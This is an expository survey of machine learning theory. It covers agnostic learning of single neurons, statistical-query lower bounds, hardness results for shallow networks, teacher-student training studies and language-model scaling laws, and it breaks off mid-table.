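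These results depend on the inputs being well behaved. *SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Single Neurons with Massart Noise* (2022) studies the case where an adversary may corrupt each label independently with probability at most some η below 1/2, so most labels are exactly those of a neuron. Even so, for arbitrary input distributions, no efficient statistical-query algorithm (a very broad class, defined below) can achieve an error within any constant factor of OPT. According to Wang and colleagues, the constant-factor problem is still open for neurons with a general bias on well-behaved inputs that are not Gaussian.

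### The cost of OPT + ε

A bound within a constant factor of OPT is a weak guarantee when OPT is large. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) trains one ReLU neuron on inputs of 1 and −1, where the label is a parity, the product of a fixed subset of the inputs. Always predicting zero has a risk of 1. Some neuron improves on this by an amount that shrinks only polynomially with the size of the subset, but with high probability the paper's variant of gradient descent improves on it by only an exponentially small amount. The trained neuron's risk is within 2·OPT, since OPT is close to 1, but not within OPT + ε for a small enough ε.

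To prove that no reasonable algorithm can do better, theorists use the statistical-query (SQ) model. In this model, the algorithm submits a function φ(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and receives the average of φ over the data distribution, with an error of at most τ, the tolerance. It never sees individual examples. An algorithm with access to examples can answer such a query by averaging φ over about 1/τ² of them. Gradient descent fits the model because each coordinate of the gradient is an average, and most other known learning algorithms fit it too. A lower bound in this model shows that an algorithm needs either many queries or a small tolerance, and the proof requires no unproven assumption such as P ≠ NP.

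*Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients* (Goel, Gollakota and Klivans, 2020) proves lower bounds for Gaussian inputs and arbitrary labels. Any statistical-query algorithm that comes within ε of the best ReLU neuron needs either a tolerance smaller than d^(−(1/ε)^b) or at least 2^(d^c)·ε queries, where b and c are positive constants. For threshold units, the critical tolerance is d^(−Θ(1/ε)), where Θ(1/ε) is a constant multiple of 1/ε. If d = 100, ε = 0.1 and the constant is 1, this tolerance is 10⁻²⁰, which corresponds to about 10⁴⁰ examples. About d/ε² = 10,000 examples would be enough for a learner with unlimited computing time. The bounds also apply to improper learners. The ReLU bound uses correlation with the labels as its measure of success, which matches squared loss as long as the learner's output is not close to zero.

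The proof uses a learner for one neuron to learn a whole layer of neurons:

1. Start with the function that is zero everywhere.
2. Work out, for every input, how the current function should change to fit the labels better.
3. Ask the agnostic learner for the neuron that best matches this change.
4. Mix that neuron into the current function with a small weight, and return to step 2.

Step 3 needs an agnostic learner rather than one that only works on realizable data, because the desired change is not itself the output of a neuron. The loop eventually learns yes-or-no labels whose average is a squashed sum of k neurons. Earlier work had shown that SQ algorithms cannot learn such labels efficiently, so they cannot efficiently learn one neuron agnostically either.

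Independently, Diakonikolas, Kane and Zarifis (2020), in *Near-Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLUs*, proved SQ lower bounds of d to a power of 1/ε for ReLU neurons and threshold units. Their bound on the number of queries grows directly with 1/ε, but for a fixed ε it is only polynomial in d, while that of Goel and colleagues is exponential in a power of d.

### Polynomial regression

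An old algorithm nearly matches these lower bounds. It replaces the neuron with a polynomial of degree D in the d inputs and fits the coefficients by least squares. This problem is convex, so the learner can find the best coefficients for any labels, but the number of coefficients grows roughly as d^D. The method is improper because it outputs a polynomial rather than a neuron.

The required degree depends on how well a polynomial can approximate the neuron. Diakonikolas and Kane (2023), in *Efficiently Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks via Schur Polynomials*, calculate how much of a ReLU each degree captures on Gaussian inputs. Their formula gives a mean squared error A of 0.011 at degree 2, and the error falls as D^(−3/2) for large degree D.

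If the best neuron has risk OPT, the triangle inequality bounds the risk of the best polynomial by (√OPT + √A)², which is OPT + 2√(OPT·A) + A. In the realizable setting the excess is just A. In the agnostic setting it also contains the square root of A, which is much larger. Here are the values for d = 100, with unlimited data:

| Degree | Coefficients | Excess risk at most, OPT = 0 | Excess risk at most, OPT = 0.25 |
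|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,151 | 0.011 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 4.6 million | 0.0046 | 0.073 |
| 10 | 47 trillion | 0.0013 | 0.037 |

For a fixed positive OPT, polynomial regression therefore needs degree about ε^(−4/3) to reach an excess risk of ε, and its running time is d to that power, up to a constant in the exponent. For threshold units, the known exponent is of order 1/ε², and the lower bound is of order 1/ε. The running time is polynomial in d for each fixed ε, but it is already impractical at ε = 0.01. *The Optimality of Polynomial Regression for Agnostic Learning under Gaussian Marginals* (2021) argues that polynomial regression is essentially the best available method within the SQ model.

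### When noise alone makes the problem hard

Mean-zero noise does little harm when the activation is non-decreasing, but it can make an otherwise easy learning problem hard when the activation oscillates. If inputs are 1 or −1, the parity of k of them equals, up to sign, a sine or cosine neuron applied to their sum. Without noise, a learner can find which k inputs determine the parity by solving a system of linear equations with Gaussian elimination. With d = 1,000 inputs and k = 10, this takes little more than 1,000 examples, although there are about 10²³ possible subsets.

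If random noise flips some of the labels, Gaussian elimination no longer works. Koehler and Wu (2025), in *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis*, describe the standard conjecture that the running time must then grow as d to a power proportional to k. Polynomial regression achieves this running time, up to the constant in the exponent. The average label for each input is still exactly a multiple of the neuron's output, so this setting is agnostic only in the sense that the labels are noisy.

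SQ lower bounds don't apply to algorithms that work with individual examples rather than averages, such as Gaussian elimination. To show that a problem is hard for every algorithm, theorists rely on unproven assumptions, often from cryptography.

### One hidden layer with noiseless labels

When the target is a network with one hidden layer of k ReLU units, and the inputs are Gaussian and there is no noise, learning is feasible if k is small. *Learning Narrow One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (2023) gave the first algorithm whose running time is polynomial in d and 1/ε for every fixed k, without special conditions on the weights. The exponent in that running time grew faster than any power of k. Diakonikolas and Kane lowered the running time to (dk/ε)^(O(k)) for networks without biases whose output weights have absolute values that sum to at most 1.

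Their algorithm uses the fact that the target depends on x only through k directions. It averages the label multiplied by polynomials of x of increasing degree. Each average is a combination of powers of the units' weight vectors, so the algorithm can find the relevant directions from the averages taken together. It then projects the inputs onto those directions and fits a polynomial in about k variables instead of d. The output is not a ReLU network, so the learner is improper.

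The positive and negative units can cancel each other in all the low-degree averages, so the algorithm has to go up to a degree proportional to k. Just writing down these averages takes time d^(Ω(k)), meaning d raised to at least a constant multiple of k. Any method that learns only from correlations between the labels and functions of x, including gradient descent on the squared loss, has the same limitation. With d = 100 and k = 5, d^k is 10 billion, although the network has only about 500 weights. If all output weights are non-negative, the units cannot cancel. Diakonikolas and Kane had earlier found a faster algorithm for that case, with running time polynomial in d/ε plus (k/ε)^(O(log² k)).

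For wide networks, even a tiny amount of noise appears to rule out fast algorithms. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) considers Gaussian noise whose size shrinks as any chosen power of 1/d. It shows that if the width grows faster than √(d log d), no polynomial-time algorithm can do noticeably better than predicting the average label, unless a fast quantum algorithm exists for approximating the shortest vector in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers widely believe that no such quantum algorithm exists.

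The hard targets are waves that oscillate along a secret direction at least about 2√d times per unit of length. A ReLU network can match a triangular wave exactly on a bounded interval, with one unit for each corner. Gaussian inputs rarely go beyond a distance of order √(log d) in a given direction, so about √(d log d) units are enough, or about 300 for d = 10,000. Finding the secret direction from slightly noisy labels is a known cryptographic problem. Li, Zadik and Zampetakis leave open the case of exponentially small or zero noise, where some very fragile method might still work.

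### Two hidden layers are hard even without noise

Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) prove in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* that no polynomial-time statistical query (SQ) algorithm can learn all ReLU networks with two hidden layers and size polynomial in the input dimension d from Gaussian inputs and exact labels. Daniely and Vardi had earlier shown hardness for three hidden layers under a cryptographic assumption.

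The proof converts a function f of bits that is hard to learn into a network on Gaussian inputs:

1. Take an example whose inputs are bits, with label f(x), and read each bit as a sign.
2. Multiply each sign by the absolute value of an independent normal number. The resulting input z has exactly a Gaussian distribution.
3. If every coordinate of z is clearly positive or negative, keep the label. If some coordinate is close to zero, fade the label to 0.

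A ReLU network can compute the new labels. It recovers the signs with steep ramps, which are wrong only near zero, where the labels shrink to zero. Since the conversion works without knowing f, anyone with a fast algorithm for learning networks could convert hard examples, train on them and so learn f. Chen and colleagues' main technical contribution was a version of step 3 that adds only one hidden layer.

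For the SQ result, f is a parity. Because Gaussian elimination can learn noiseless parities, Chen and colleagues also use a function from a cryptographic problem called learning with rounding, in which the learner is given rounded sums involving a secret vector. Rounding is deterministic, so the labels are an exact function of the inputs. No known algorithm recovers the secret quickly, and if the problem is indeed hard, no polynomial-time algorithm of any kind can learn two-hidden-layer networks from Gaussian examples.

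If the learner can choose its inputs and see the exact label for each one, it can learn networks with one hidden layer in polynomial time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, learning networks of some larger constant depth remains hard even with such queries.

### Arbitrary labels and one hidden layer

Polynomial regression also works for layers of neurons. Koehler and Wu allow arbitrary labels and compare the learner with the best average of k neurons whose weight vectors have length 1. The required degree doesn't depend on k, because if each neuron is within ε of a polynomial of degree D, the average of the neurons is within ε of the average of those polynomials.

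Koehler and Wu's main advance is to require only that large inputs are rare, whereas earlier analyses relied on the special structure of the Gaussian distribution. For sub-Gaussian inputs, whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, the number of examples is at most of order ε⁻³·d^(O(1/ε²)) for ReLU neurons and ε⁻³·d^(O(log²(1/ε))) for sigmoid neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound is larger for ReLU because its corner is hard to approximate with a polynomial, while the sigmoid is smooth. With ε = 0.1 and all constants in the exponents set to 1, the powers of d are 100 for ReLU and about 5 for sigmoid. If the inputs have heavier, exponential tails, the exponent for ReLU rises to exp(O(1/ε)).

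The table lists the main results of this section. "Hard" means that no polynomial-time algorithm of the stated type exists, or that none exists under the stated assumption.

| Network to compete with | Labels | Inputs | Guarantee | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ReLU neuron | from the neuron, mean-zero noise | bounded and spread out | OPT + ε | polynomial |
| One ReLU neuron | arbitrary | Gaussian | O(OPT) + ε | polynomial |
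| One ReLU neuron | arbitrary | Gaussian | OPT + ε | d to a power of 1/ε; hard for SQ methods |
| One ReLU neuron | up to a share η corrupted | arbitrary | O(OPT) + ε | hard for SQ methods |
| Average of k ReLU neurons | arbitrary | sub-Gaussian | OPT + ε | d^(O(1/ε²)) |
| One hidden layer, k units | exact | Gaussian | ε | (dk/ε)^(O(k)) |
| One hidden layer, more than about √(d log d) units | tiny Gaussian noise | Gaussian | slightly better than a constant | hard under a lattice assumption |
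| Two hidden layers | exact | Gaussian | ε | hard for SQ methods, and for all methods under a cryptographic assumption |

All the hardness results concern the worst targets in each class, many of which hide a parity or a direction in the labels. One way to exclude such targets is to weaken the benchmark. In smoothed agnostic learning, the learner competes with the lowest risk the class can reach with a little Gaussian noise added to every input. A rule that depends on fine details of the input does badly under this noise, so the learner no longer has to match it. For yes-or-no rules that depend on only k directions, and noise of size ρ, Koehler and Wu's learner needs about d^(poly(k·log(1/ε)/ρ²)) examples, where poly stands for a fixed power. With k and ρ fixed, the exponent grows with a power of log(1/ε) instead of a power of 1/ε.

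## What happens when one network is trained on labels from another?

A network trained on the outputs of another network with the same architecture can fit them exactly, but gradient methods often fail to find the exact solution, even with plentiful noiseless data. A network smaller than the one that produced the labels cannot reach zero error, although it may predict better than one of the same size when examples are scarce. A larger network is usually easier to train. For some kinds of smaller network, a wide enough network provably does almost as well as the best network of that kind, whatever the labels are.

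### Teacher and student

A network called the teacher produces the labels, and another, called the student, is trained on them. The experimenter chooses the teacher's architecture and weights, draws inputs (usually from a Gaussian distribution) and computes the labels, sometimes adding noise. The student is trained only on these examples. If the student's architecture can express the teacher, OPT is known in advance to be zero without noise and the noise variance with it.

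Theorists also study an idealised student that is given the teacher's activation, the noise level and the distribution from which the experimenter drew the teacher's weights. It averages the predictions of all possible teachers, weighted by how well they fit the data. No method has a lower expected squared error, so this "Bayes-optimal" student shows how much can be learned from the examples with unlimited computing time.

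Experimenters measure the prediction error on new inputs and how well the student recovers the teacher's weights. For recovery, they usually report the overlap, which is the inner product of a student unit's weight vector and a teacher unit's, both scaled to length 1. The overlap is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Swapping two hidden units leaves the function unchanged, so the order of the units doesn't matter.

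A student network can match its teacher's outputs exactly without recovering the teacher's weights. For example, if the units square their inputs, the teacher x₁² + x₂² equals ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)², so a student with weight vectors at 45 degrees to the teacher's computes the same function.

### Students that miss an exact solution

*Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a student reaches the exact solution. The teacher and student each had one hidden layer, with the same number of units. Each student trained on 10,000 noiseless Gaussian examples, first by following the gradient with an equation solver and then with a second-order optimiser. The researchers trained 50 students from different random starts on each teacher and counted a run as a success if its loss fell below 10⁻¹⁸. A wide gap separated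 the losses below this threshold from those above it.

The experiments compared three types of teacher. "Spread" teachers had weight vectors pointing in directions as different as possible, and half their output weights were 1 and half were −1. "Random" teachers had normally distributed weights and no biases, the usual choice in this literature. "Bunched" teachers had all their weight vectors within 22.5 degrees of a common direction, and all their output weights were 1. The table gives the share of successes among 1,500 runs with ReLU units and two inputs.

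| Units in teacher and student | Spread teachers | Random teachers | Bunched teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72% | 67% | 52% |
| 4 | 65% | 48% | 31% |
| 8 | 50% | 27% | 8% |

With 16 units, most runs did not finish in the time allowed, and at most 10% of the finished runs succeeded. More inputs generally helped. With four units, going from two inputs to eight raised the success rate from 65% to 82% for spread teachers and from 31% to 63% for bunched ones.

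A student with four units and two inputs has only 17 weights, so 10,000 noiseless examples are more than enough to determine them. The failures are therefore entirely optimisation error. They are also unrelated to the cryptographic targets used to prove worst-case hardness, because these teachers are tiny and several random starts are often enough to fit them.

Unsuccessful students failed in one of two ways. In some, the line along which a ReLU unit bends had moved past all the data. If such a unit is zero on every example, it gets no gradient and never recovers. If it is linear on every example, an output weight of the wrong sign may prevent the bend from returning to the data. In other students, all the units still bent within the data, but the weights had settled in a poor local minimum. For example, two student units may align with the same teacher unit and leave another teacher unit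 unmatched.

Sandbrink and colleagues worked out the loss for two units without biases, assuming unlimited Gaussian data and output weights that are always optimal. Every path they simulated led to the exact solution when the teacher's output weights had the same sign, but some ended in poor minima when the signs differed. In ordinary training, however, same-sign teachers were slightly harder to learn. Unlimited Gaussian data has no edge, so the calculation leaves out the tendency of same-sign teachers to push student units past the edge of the data. In larger networks, bunched teachers also caused more units to leave the data, while spread teachers led to more poor minima inside it.

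Training the output weights faster and the hidden biases slower raised the success rate for all three types of teacher, because the output weights could correct their signs before the hidden units drifted away. Replacing gradient flow with the Adam optimiser did not help.

### Training close to the exact solution

*A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point* (Couto, Mourão and colleagues, 2025) starts the student at the teacher's own weights plus a little noise, so the student does not have to find the solution from far away. Near the solution the loss is approximately a quadratic bowl, and its curvature in each direction is an eigenvalue λ of the matrix of second derivatives. An error in that direction adds a term to the loss that shrinks as e^(−2λt), where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. This term halves every 0.35 units of time when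 λ = 1 and every 35 units when λ = 0.01, so the smallest non-zero eigenvalue sets the speed late in training. For units that apply the error function (a sigmoid shape), many eigenvalues lie near zero and move closer to it as the network grows.

Moving the weights in a direction with zero curvature does not change the function, to leading order, so the number of non-zero eigenvalues works as an effective number of parameters. A network with ten inputs, ten hidden units and no biases has 110 weights. If the units are linear, the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so only 10 combinations of weights matter. If the activation is x + x², the effective number of parameters is 65. For error-function units, Couto and colleagues always found the full 110. In the linear case, fitting noisy labels is ordinary linear regression with 10 coefficients, so the expected error on new inputs is about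 10σ²/n for noise of variance σ², not 110σ²/n.

### How many examples reveal the teacher?

Statistical physicists studied this question with large matched networks around 1990. In *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992) considered both "realizable" rules and "unrealizable" ones, which no network of the given architecture can compute. They found that the number of examples, n, needed for a given reduction in error should generally grow in proportion to the number of weights. With smooth units and continuous weights, the error falls gradually as a power of n. In *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung had found that it falls as 1/n when the training error is a smooth function of the weights.

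If the weights can take only a few values, the error can instead drop abruptly to zero. Baum and Lyuu proved this in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* for a single threshold unit whose d weights are all 1 or −1. Given the teacher's labels on about 2.08d random inputs of 1s and −1s, it is very unlikely that any other such unit fits them all. With d = 100, even a unit that differs from the teacher in one weight gives a different answer on about 8% of inputs, so the chance that it agrees with the teacher on all 208 examples is about 3 in 100 million. Units that differ in more weights are far more numerous, but they disagree with the teacher more often. With continuous weights, some units are always arbitrarily close to the teacher, so the error can only shrink gradually.

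The worst-case rate V/n does not show such jumps. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, developed bounds that do.

Seung and colleagues found that approximations that work well for realizable rules generally fail to predict the shape of the learning curve for unrealizable rules. For these rules, adding randomness to training can lower the error, and there can be many nearly equal minima with high barriers between them.

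### Strong units first

More recent work covers networks whose width is proportional to the number of inputs. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) analyses the Bayes-optimal student when the number of examples is comparable to the number of weights. With few examples per weight, the student learns combinations of the teacher's weights but not the individual units, as in the example of squared inputs above. Above a threshold number of examples per weight, student units begin to align with individual teacher units, starting with those that have the largest output weights. If all output weights are equal, almost all units align at once. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025) calls the two phases "universal" and "specialisation".

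Even with enough examples, training may not find the aligned solution. For some teachers, the algorithms that Barbier and colleagues tried either got stuck or took time exponential in d.

Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, give a formula for when each unit becomes recoverable. They study noisy labels and activations with no quadratic part, such as tanh. A teacher unit with output weight v can be recovered if

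(n/d)·v²/(σ² + error) > λ,

where σ² is the noise variance, "error" is the Bayes-optimal student's current prediction error and λ depends on the activation. Each unit has d incoming weights, so n/d is the number of examples per weight of that unit. The error appears next to σ² because, as in the linear model of double descent, whatever the student has not learned acts as extra label noise.

For an activation proportional to z³ − 3z, solving their equations gives λ ≈ 1.46, and the overlap jumps from 0 to about 0.65 at the threshold. Suppose the teacher has 200 inputs and 100 units, with output weights proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The target has variance 1 and so does the noise. The equations then give:

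| Examples | Examples per teacher weight | Recoverable units | Error from recovered units | Error from the other units | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 6 | 0.070 | 0.088 | 0.158 |
| 80,000 | 4 | 12 | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.076 |
| 320,000 | 16 | 25 | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.034 |
| 1.3 million | 64 | 51 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.014 |
| 5.1 million | 256 | 100 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.004 |
| 20 million | 1,024 | 100 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 |

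At first, quadrupling the number of examples about doubles the number of recoverable units and roughly halves the error. Once all the units are recoverable, quadrupling the number of examples divides the error by four, the usual 1/n rate for a target inside the class.

Nguyen and Barbier's derivation relies on assumptions about how the remaining units average out that are standard in physics but unproven for these networks, so it is not a proof. Their simulations match the predicted errors and overlaps, but the simulations started from the teacher's weights for the units predicted to be recoverable, so they do not test which units can be recovered. The theory also assumes Gaussian inputs.

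### Smaller students

When the student has fewer units than the teacher, the learning problem is agnostic, so the student's error has a positive lower bound. For the teacher in the table, a student that copies the 10 strongest units leaves 5.2% of the target's variance unexplained, however many examples it is trained on. The unexplained share is 2.4% with 20 units and 0.6% with 50.

For a small sample this floor may not matter, because the student cannot learn the weaker units from so few examples anyway. Nguyen and Barbier trained students with Adam on a tanh teacher with 100 units, 200 inputs, the same pattern of output weights and a noise variance of 0.01. With 40,000 examples, or two per teacher weight, a narrower student had a lower test error than one as wide as the teacher. The error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the student's width, then rose again as the width increased further.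 The best width was close to the number of recoverable units. While some units remain unrecoverable, that number grows as √(n/d) for this pattern of output weights, so a designer can double the width each time the sample quadruples instead of searching for the best width again.

The extra units hurt because of how the student trains. The Bayes-optimal student has all 100 units but is not hurt by them, since it averages over everything the examples leave undetermined. A student trained with Adam settles on one set of weights, and its extra units fit noise. With large samples, the Adam-trained student instead failed to learn the weakest 5% or so of the teacher's units. Nguyen and Barbier could not tell whether this was due to a general limit on efficient algorithms or to their training settings.

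### Larger students

A student with more units than the teacher can also represent it exactly, and in many more ways. If a teacher unit has output weight 1, two student units with the same incoming weights can split it into 0.3 and 0.7, or in any other proportion. Extra units also make it more likely that one of them starts in a good position. In Sandbrink and colleagues' experiments with a single unit, students never succeeded when their output weight started with the wrong sign, and they often failed when they started at a large angle to the teacher. As a rough illustration, suppose a student unit needs the right sign and a starting angle below 90 degrees, which happens one time in four. The chance that no unit meets both conditions for a given teacher unit is 32% with four student units, 10% with eight and 1% with sixteen.

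In *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026) trained students with 10 units on a teacher with 2, and students with 25 units on a teacher with 5, keeping the output weights fixed. During training, the student units formed groups, and the units in each group copied the same teacher unit. From the units' activity alone, without labels, Mele and colleagues could pick out a small subset of student units that contained a copy of each teacher unit.

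Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang (2018), in *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers*, describe two findings. Roi Livni and colleagues found that stochastic gradient descent converges faster when the student has more parameters than the teacher. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues found that one can often compress a large trained network into a much smaller one without losing accuracy, but that training the smaller one directly gives worse results. But according to Sandbrink and colleagues, earlier work found some hard teachers that even students twice as wide rarely matched.

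### A guarantee for very wide students

Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved that a wide student can also learn when no teacher produced the labels. Their benchmark class consists of networks with one hidden layer of k smooth units, such as sine or sigmoid units, and weight vectors of length 1. OPT is the lowest risk in this class for a convex loss. The student has m ReLU units and trains by stochastic gradient descent, using one example per step. If m is larger than some polynomial in k, 1/ε and the complexity of the activation, the student's expected risk, averaged over the training steps, is at most OPT + ε. For networks with one output, the number of examples is of order

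C²k²/ε²,

up to powers of log m, where C measures the complexity of the activation. Going from a million student units to a trillion only doubles log m.

The guarantee is agnostic because it holds for any joint distribution of inputs of length at most 1 and bounded labels. The learner is improper because it outputs a wide ReLU network, while the benchmark class contains narrow networks with smooth units.

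The proof relies on the student's weights barely moving, so that each ReLU unit stays active on nearly the same inputs as at the random start. With each unit's active inputs fixed, the output is linear in the hidden weights and the loss is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Allen-Zhu and colleagues also show that some weights near the start, differing from it by order 1/m in each unit, approximate the best network in the benchmark class.

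This explains why the width hardly affects the number of examples needed. For a convex loss, the number of gradient steps needed grows with the squared distance to a good solution times the squared length of the gradient. Doubling the width halves the squared distance, because twice as many units each move half as far, and doubles the squared length of the gradient, so the product stays the same. As in the norm-based bounds for networks with more weights than examples, what matters is the size of the change in the weights, not the number of weights. Such a student does not have to recover any teacher units, unlike the students whose units form groups.

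The theorem has several limits:

- It does not cover ReLU teachers efficiently. The smooth approximations to a ReLU that the paper considers have a complexity that grows exponentially in 1/ε.
- The benchmark's weights must stay small. For large weights the complexity can grow exponentially, and competing with a single sigmoid unit whose weights are polynomially large is as hard as agnostically learning a threshold unit. Gaussian inputs have length about √d, so rescaling them to length 1 multiplies the weights by √d. This is why the theorem does not contradict the hardness results for Gaussian inputs.
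- The training is simplified, since only the hidden weights change while the biases and output weights keep their random starting values.
- The constants are enormous. Using the value of 10⁴ that the paper suggests for one constant in C, ten sine units and ε = 0.1 give about 3·10¹³ examples before logarithms, and the theorem formally applies only to much smaller ε.

For two hidden layers, Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove a weaker bound of (1 + γ)·OPT + ε for any constant γ up to 1/4. The proof requires an added penalty that spreads the weights evenly over the units, but it no longer requires the weights to stay near their initial values, so the two layers can influence each other.

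Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, then studied deeper networks whose units square their inputs, both with a student learning from a teacher and in an agnostic version. A variant of stochastic gradient descent learns certain deep targets in polynomial time, while kernel methods, which fit a linear combination of fixed features, need far more examples or time. The targets must be quite special, since each layer has to contribute much less than the one before it. The depth must also grow more slowly than log log d, where d is the number of inputs. For a million inputs, log log d is only about 4 in base 2.

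### What carries over to natural data

With a matched teacher and noiseless labels, Sandbrink and colleagues could attribute every failure to training and test remedies. Researchers cannot do this with natural data because the lowest possible training loss is unknown. Distillation is a compromise that uses a network already trained on natural data as the teacher. The inputs can then be natural, and the labels are still realizable for a student of the same architecture.

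Changing only the type of teacher moved the success rate from 31% to 65% for networks of the same size, so results with random teachers may not carry over to other targets. Sandbrink and colleagues point out that the weights of trained networks are also more structured than random weights. Nguyen and Barbier motivate their pattern of output weights with the power laws found in images and word frequencies, but concede that these do not directly measure how important a network's features are.

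A learning curve also may not show whether the target lies inside the class. In the table of recoverable units, the target is exactly a network of the student's architecture, yet the error falls roughly as 1/√n from 20,000 examples to over a million. If the teacher had infinitely many units with the same pattern of output weights, no finite student could match it, but the curve over that range would look almost the same. Balancing approximation error against estimation error gives the same 1/√n rate, because the approximation error falls as 1/m with m units. The two curves separate only after several million examples, when the finite teacher has no units left to recover.

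## Do large trained models show the same trade-off between size and data?

Large trained models show this trade-off only in part. If a language model sees each piece of text once, a larger model generally does better on the same data, and the trade-off arises because size and data both use up a limited computing budget. If training repeats a limited supply of text, there is often a best size beyond which larger models do worse, though stronger weight decay can remove this effect.

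Natural text and photographs do not come from any known network, so developers of large models work in the agnostic setting and cannot compute OPT. They train many smaller models, measure each one's loss, and fit a formula for loss as a function of model size and amount of data. They call this formula a scaling law and use it to plan training runs that are too expensive to try out first.

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the preceding ones. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2), or about 14%. Each token is a training example, so n is the number of training tokens.

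### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion weights on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the formula

loss = E + A/W^α + B/n^β

and found E = 1.69, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. To test their conclusions they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, which had four times as many weights and had used the same amount of computation on 300 billion tokens.

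Hoffmann and colleagues' fit was wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs from the coloured dots in a published plot and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, with standard errors of about 0.02 on the exponents. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the fitting errors over runs instead of summing them, which made their optimiser stop too early. Their reported error bars were also so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 runs. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fits the same data and gets almost the same values as the corrected fit.

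### Comparing the formula with the error split

Hoffmann and colleagues derived the formula by splitting the loss into noise, approximation error and the remaining error. With this loss, the noise is the entropy of text, which is how unpredictable the next token is even for an ideal predictor. The table uses the corrected fit.

| Term | Counterpart in the error split | 1 billion weights, 20 billion tokens | 70 billion weights, 1.4 trillion tokens |
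|---|---|---|---|
| E | noise | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| A/W^α | approximation error | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| B/n^β | estimation and optimisation error | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Total | risk | 2.53 | 1.97 |

The last term combines two kinds of error because, with a single pass over the data, n sets both the number of examples and the number of training steps.

This last term differs from the classical estimation error, which is roughly W/n and grows with the size of the network, because B/n^β doesn't contain W. Hoffmann and colleagues assumed this form because the convergence rate of stochastic gradient methods depends on how smooth the loss is, not on the number of weights. With a fixed amount of data, the loss given by their formula therefore keeps falling as the model grows. With 20 billion tokens, it is 2.53 for a billion weights and 2.21 for a trillion. Over the same range, W/n would rise from 0.05 to 50, so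 a bound built on it has a best network size.

Some runs contradict the formula. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per weight, whose losses were up to 70% higher than those of other runs with similar compute, and they could not explain why. These runs had far more weights than examples, a setting in which classical theory predicts poor generalization.

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested whether size and data really contribute separately. If they did, the benefit of extra weights would not depend on n. In a public set of 404 runs, extra weights helped more when there was more data. The classical W/n term has the same property, since extra weights do less harm when n is large. Videau and colleagues therefore raise the sum of the two terms to a power k:

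loss = E + (A/W^α + B/n^β)^k.

On two sets of runs, k was between 0.31 and 0.45. On one of these, the new formula cut the average error in predicting the largest runs from smaller ones from 5.2% to 0.7%. On the original Chinchilla runs, k is much closer to 1 and the two formulas do about equally well. The new formula still never predicts that a larger model will do worse.

The fitted E is also a poor measure of the noise. When Videau and colleagues allowed k to vary, E fell from 0.45 to 0.03 on one set of runs and from 1.75 to 1.14 on the other. None of the runs were large enough for the loss to level off, so the data do not determine how much of the loss is constant and how much is shrinking slowly. We can't tell from a scaling law how close a model is to the best possible predictor.

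### Splitting a fixed compute budget

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, two to compute the prediction and four to compute the gradient. The total is C = 6Wn. For a fixed budget C, the best split follows in three steps:

1. Substitute n = C/(6W), which gives loss = E + A·W^(−α) + B·(6W/C)^β.
2. Set the derivative with respect to W to zero. This gives α·A/W^α = β·B/n^β.
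3. Solve for W. The result is W^(α+β) = (αA/βB)·(C/6)^β.

So the best W grows as C^(β/(α+β)), and the best n grows as C^(α/(α+β)). With compute fixed, making the model 1% larger lowers the size term by α percent but requires 1% fewer tokens, which raises the data term by β percent. At the best split these changes cancel. The classical rule for choosing a network's size similarly balances two terms, but there the data are fixed and a larger network is harder to estimate, whereas here a model larger than the best W does worse only because it leaves less compute for data.

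At the best split, the loss above E falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The next table compares the original and corrected fits. Its third column gives the best split for Chinchilla's compute, calculated as C = 6Wn.

| Fit | Growth of W and n with compute | Best split for Chinchilla's budget | Extra compute to halve the loss above E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | C^0.46 and C^0.54 | 41 billion weights, 2.4 trillion tokens | 88 times |
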